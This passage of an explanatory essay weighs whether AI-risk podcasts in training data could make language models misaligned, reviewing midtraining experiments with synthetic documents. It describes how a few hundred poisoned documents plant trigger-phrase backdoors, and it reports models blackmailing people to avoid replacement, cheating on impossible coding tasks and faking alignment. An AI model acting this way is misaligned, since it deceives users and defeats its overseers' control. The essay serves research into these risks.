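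Each question puts the model in a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One of the printed source passages sounds like an interview, since the speaker refers to "a lot of these things you're talking about". The speaker argues for directing AI labour towards safety. Claude turned this passage into a question in which an AI has to recommend how a laboratory should divide its computing power. The misaligned answer is to favour making AI more capable, because impressive demonstrations would attract funding that might later pay for safety research. Most of the misaligned answers are similarly tempting, and few are openly evil.

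Other models then wrote the synthetic documents from the questions, about 2,800 per question for each of the two choices, in forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each document had to explain why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative. A remark by one of Patel's guests could therefore influence the training text only after one model had turned it into a dilemma and another had turned the dilemma into, say, a textbook chapter, so little of the guest's wording would survive.

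The team also had Claude write 1,503 questions from an AI safety textbook. The team made no synthetic documents from these, so the questions test whether a model has learned more than the right answers to familiar situations.

### Results before and after post-training

The team asked every question in eight ways, using four wordings and both orders of the answers. It then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. In further runs, it added synthetic documents only in the last billion tokens before post-training, where they made up half of the text.

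The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last two columns, the team first told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Article and podcast questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article and podcast questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
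| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Aligned documents had by far the largest effect of the four main conditions, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Misaligned documents added throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points on the questions they came from and didn't change it on the textbook questions.

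A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% means that the model had no clear preference, not that it had learned to prefer bad behaviour. The unfiltered model's 45% is also close to chance. That model was the most inclined to pick an answer by its position, which moves its rate towards 50% because the team averaged over both orders. This may explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Chance can't explain the 9%, or the 74% for the model that got misaligned documents at the end.

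After post-training, the rate for the model that had trained on misaligned documents throughout fell from 51% to 21%, lower than for either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, its rate was 27%, still below the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour early on represents it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. They could not fully explain the pattern, though. The model's rate had already started falling early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents.

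Timing seems to matter a great deal. The same kind of document made the final model better when the team spread it through training and worse when they put it at the end. If this holds for larger models, a frightening interview in the pretraining data is less of a worry than one a developer selects for the last stage of training.

The team could afford to train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which these models couldn't attempt. The questions do seem to measure something real, because GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time normally and 99% of the time when the team told it to answer as a misaligned AI would.

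### How much of this applies to podcasts

The experiment gives some support to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence about podcasts because it did not compare models whose training corpora differed only in their transcripts.

The filter removed far more than debate about AI risk. The filtered corpus kept 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, so the filter took out 46.5 billion. The podcast search index described earlier comes to 15.1 million tokens at its reported length, so the filter removed about

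46,500,000,000 ÷ 15,100,000 ≈ 3,100 times

as much text. That text included machine-learning papers, software articles, military news and stories about robots. Any of it could have caused the drop from 45% to 31%, and removing only the podcasts would probably not have produced a measurable change.

The added documents came to 5.5 billion tokens, about 360 times the podcast estimate, or about 540 times if the index is only 839 hours long. There is no good reason to think that the effect is proportional to the amount of text, since the late documents had nearly five times the effect of the ones spread throughout training, with a tenth of the tokens. If it were proportional, the podcasts would raise the rate of misaligned choices by about 6 ÷ 360, or 0.02 of a percentage point.

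The synthetic documents were also unusually concentrated. Each was about one AI making one decision, and they averaged about 740 tokens, or less than four minutes of talk. Patel's interview with Yudkowsky is 65 times as long, and much of it is about other things, such as whether people could check an alignment proposal. An hour of podcast therefore probably has much less influence on a model than the same number of tokens from these documents.

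The results also look stronger because the team wrote the documents from the article and podcast questions, then tested the models on those same questions. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and on them the misaligned documents had no effect unless the team added them late in training. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so even the textbook questions are closer to the synthetic documents than a real user's request would be.

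### When a few documents are enough

Text that makes up a small share of the corpus may still have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker would have to add to a model's pretraining data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody uses a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each malicious document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

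With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The 250 documents contain as much text as 35 hours of interviews, and many podcasts have more than 35 hours about AI. The documents' share of the training data is also close to 0.0002%, the middle estimate for AI-risk talk in a 15-trillion-token corpus. Since 250 documents were enough to change the model's behaviour in this experiment, the small percentage alone is a weak reason to dismiss the podcasts.

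The malicious documents probably worked because they all paired the same response with a phrase that hardly appeared anywhere else, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. Podcast guests disagree with each other, and a model also learns about AI from billions of tokens of news, research, fiction and product reviews. A transcript has no trigger phrase to set it apart from that text. For podcasts to work like a backdoor, a model would have to associate some rare situation with these interviews and little else. A test in which an AI learns that its developers plan to replace it might be such a situation, but that is speculation.

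Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors can fade. They taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the switch slowly became less reliable as they continued training the model on clean text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the main result concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. In a separate test, the team made a model obey harmful requests after a trigger by using a small number of malicious examples in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The number of malicious examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this attack happened late in training, when a model is unlikely to be trained on a podcast transcript.

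### OpenAI's test with a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeats part of the work by Tice and colleagues with a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each. They did not train a third copy on either set. All three then went through reasoning training, which rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

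As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on the original multiple-choice questions, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the first experiment, and all three models chose the aligned answer much more often. The harm from the misaligned documents also tended to fade during reasoning training.

In more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. The researchers checked whether the models deceived users in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, whether they would blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced, and whether they cheated on impossible coding tasks. In the conversation tests, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as the untreated copy did. The misaligned documents helped more than the aligned ones on a test of concern for human well-being, while the aligned documents did better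 on blackmail. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the averages did not differ significantly.

This result counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a model copies whatever AI does in its training text. If stories of treacherous AI and stories of loyal AI have the same effect, the subject may matter more than how the AI behaves. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more prominent to the model, so it later learned good behaviour more easily. If so, podcasts about AI risk might be slightly useful. But the researchers warn that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the models may have become better at noticing tests rather than better behaved.

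### Anthropic's midtraining

Anthropic got more encouraging results with other documents. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

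To change those expectations, the researchers trained models on synthetic stories about well-behaved AI and on documents discussing Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Training on a large mixture of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

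Some of these synthetic documents were invented podcasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most effective documents included those that imitated ordinary pretraining text, and they give podcast transcripts, blog posts and academic papers as examples. One subtype they mention is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. The instructions allowed the writing model to criticise the constitution, but any words it attributed to Claude had to follow the constitution, because the model trained on the documents might otherwise learn to behave like the fictional Claude.

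The researchers think the original bad expectations most likely came from science fiction. The press reported this, for instance in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), which also quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". But the experiments only tested a remedy. Nobody removed the science fiction to see if the blackmail stopped, so the results can't show how much of the problem came from novels, podcasts or anything else.

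It's unclear why Anthropic's documents worked in realistic tests and those in OpenAI's experiment didn't. Both companies used a similar amount of text, with Anthropic's largest sets at 300 million tokens or more. The reason could be that Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour at length, whereas those in OpenAI's experiment described single decisions. It could also be that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

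Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied in more detail how such documents combine with fine-tuning. In a toy example, they trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. The first copy's documents attributed it to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of preference, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

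A later experiment tested documents explaining why an AI should accept its own replacement. Combined with fine-tuning, these documents cut harmful behaviour in the replacement scenario from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to that reduction.

The cheese example points to a more specific worry about AI-risk podcasts. Developers train a model on examples of honest, helpful behaviour, but a model could produce that behaviour either because it has good values or because it is pretending until nobody is watching. Interviews about deceptive alignment describe the second explanation in detail. If documents can determine which motive a model attaches to a preference for cream cheese, they might do the same for honesty, though none of these teams tested that.

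### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical of midtraining as a safety method. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, they invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules for sharing out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

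When the two motives conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the answer clearly favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so chatting with it would not have revealed the change.

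The model also had trouble with rules it knew only from the documents. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two clauses in general terms, without worked examples of an AI applying them. Podcast guests also usually talk about AI in general terms, which is another reason to expect interviews to have a weaker effect than the synthetic documents in these experiments.

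Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods. If their result holds more widely, a few hundred good examples late in training might undo whatever a model picked up from pessimistic interviews. The same number of bad examples might also undo the proposed remedy, a large collection of stories about kind machines. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. All four, including the one previously trained on aligned documents, began giving bad answers on unrelated subjects.

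### Removing AI-risk text or adding accounts of good behaviour

A developer who wants to act on this evidence can remove AI-risk text from the corpus, add text about well-behaved AI, or both.

The best argument for removal is that, before post-training, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 22% of the time on questions the synthetic documents did not cover, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model. Removal also doesn't require the developer to describe how a good AI would behave. It can also keep a model from learning how developers monitor its reasoning, which adding stories cannot do.

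But filtering is hard to do well. The word list that Tice and colleagues used also removed a news story about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, which was unlikely to teach a model to misbehave. They accept that the list would be too crude for a commercial model. Even a precise filter would remove information about a subject that people will ask the model about, and make the model less useful to the researchers who hoped to build assistants from this material. The filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on tests of manipulative and callous personality traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should act and answered closer to random.

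Adding text worked much better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It is also easier to try, because a developer can do it at the end of training with an existing model. Small commercial models wrote a billion tokens of the synthetic documents for about $500. When a model was trained on aligned documents, filtering its corpus as well made no consistent difference after post-training. Models given the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless made misaligned choices 7% of the time with filtering and 9% without. Models not given the instruction made them 16% of the time with filtering and 13% without.

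One drawback is that models trained on the aligned documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Choosing the right text is also difficult. Tice and colleagues tried 880 million tokens of fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, but it had far less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. Yet Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories. Their stories followed Claude's constitution, and their models were probably much more capable, but nobody has worked out which of these differences mattered. The developer also has to decide what counts as good behaviour, and a bad actor could use the same method to teach a model their own values.

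I think adding text is the better choice for now, at least as far as podcasts are concerned.

Five hundred million tokens of good examples would be more than thirty times the combined length of all the interviews in the podcast index, and a model trained on both would still learn what the guests had said.

The two approaches overlap. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers, sees why that would work and decides against it. Apart from that decision, they contain much of the same material as an alarming interview. Tice and colleagues propose adding accounts of good behaviour, filtering out only the most harmful material, and giving the remaining discussion of misaligned AI more context. For a podcast transcript, the context could be speaker labels and a sentence explaining that the guest is imagining a machine's thoughts. Testing this would take few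 resources, but nobody seems to have tried it.
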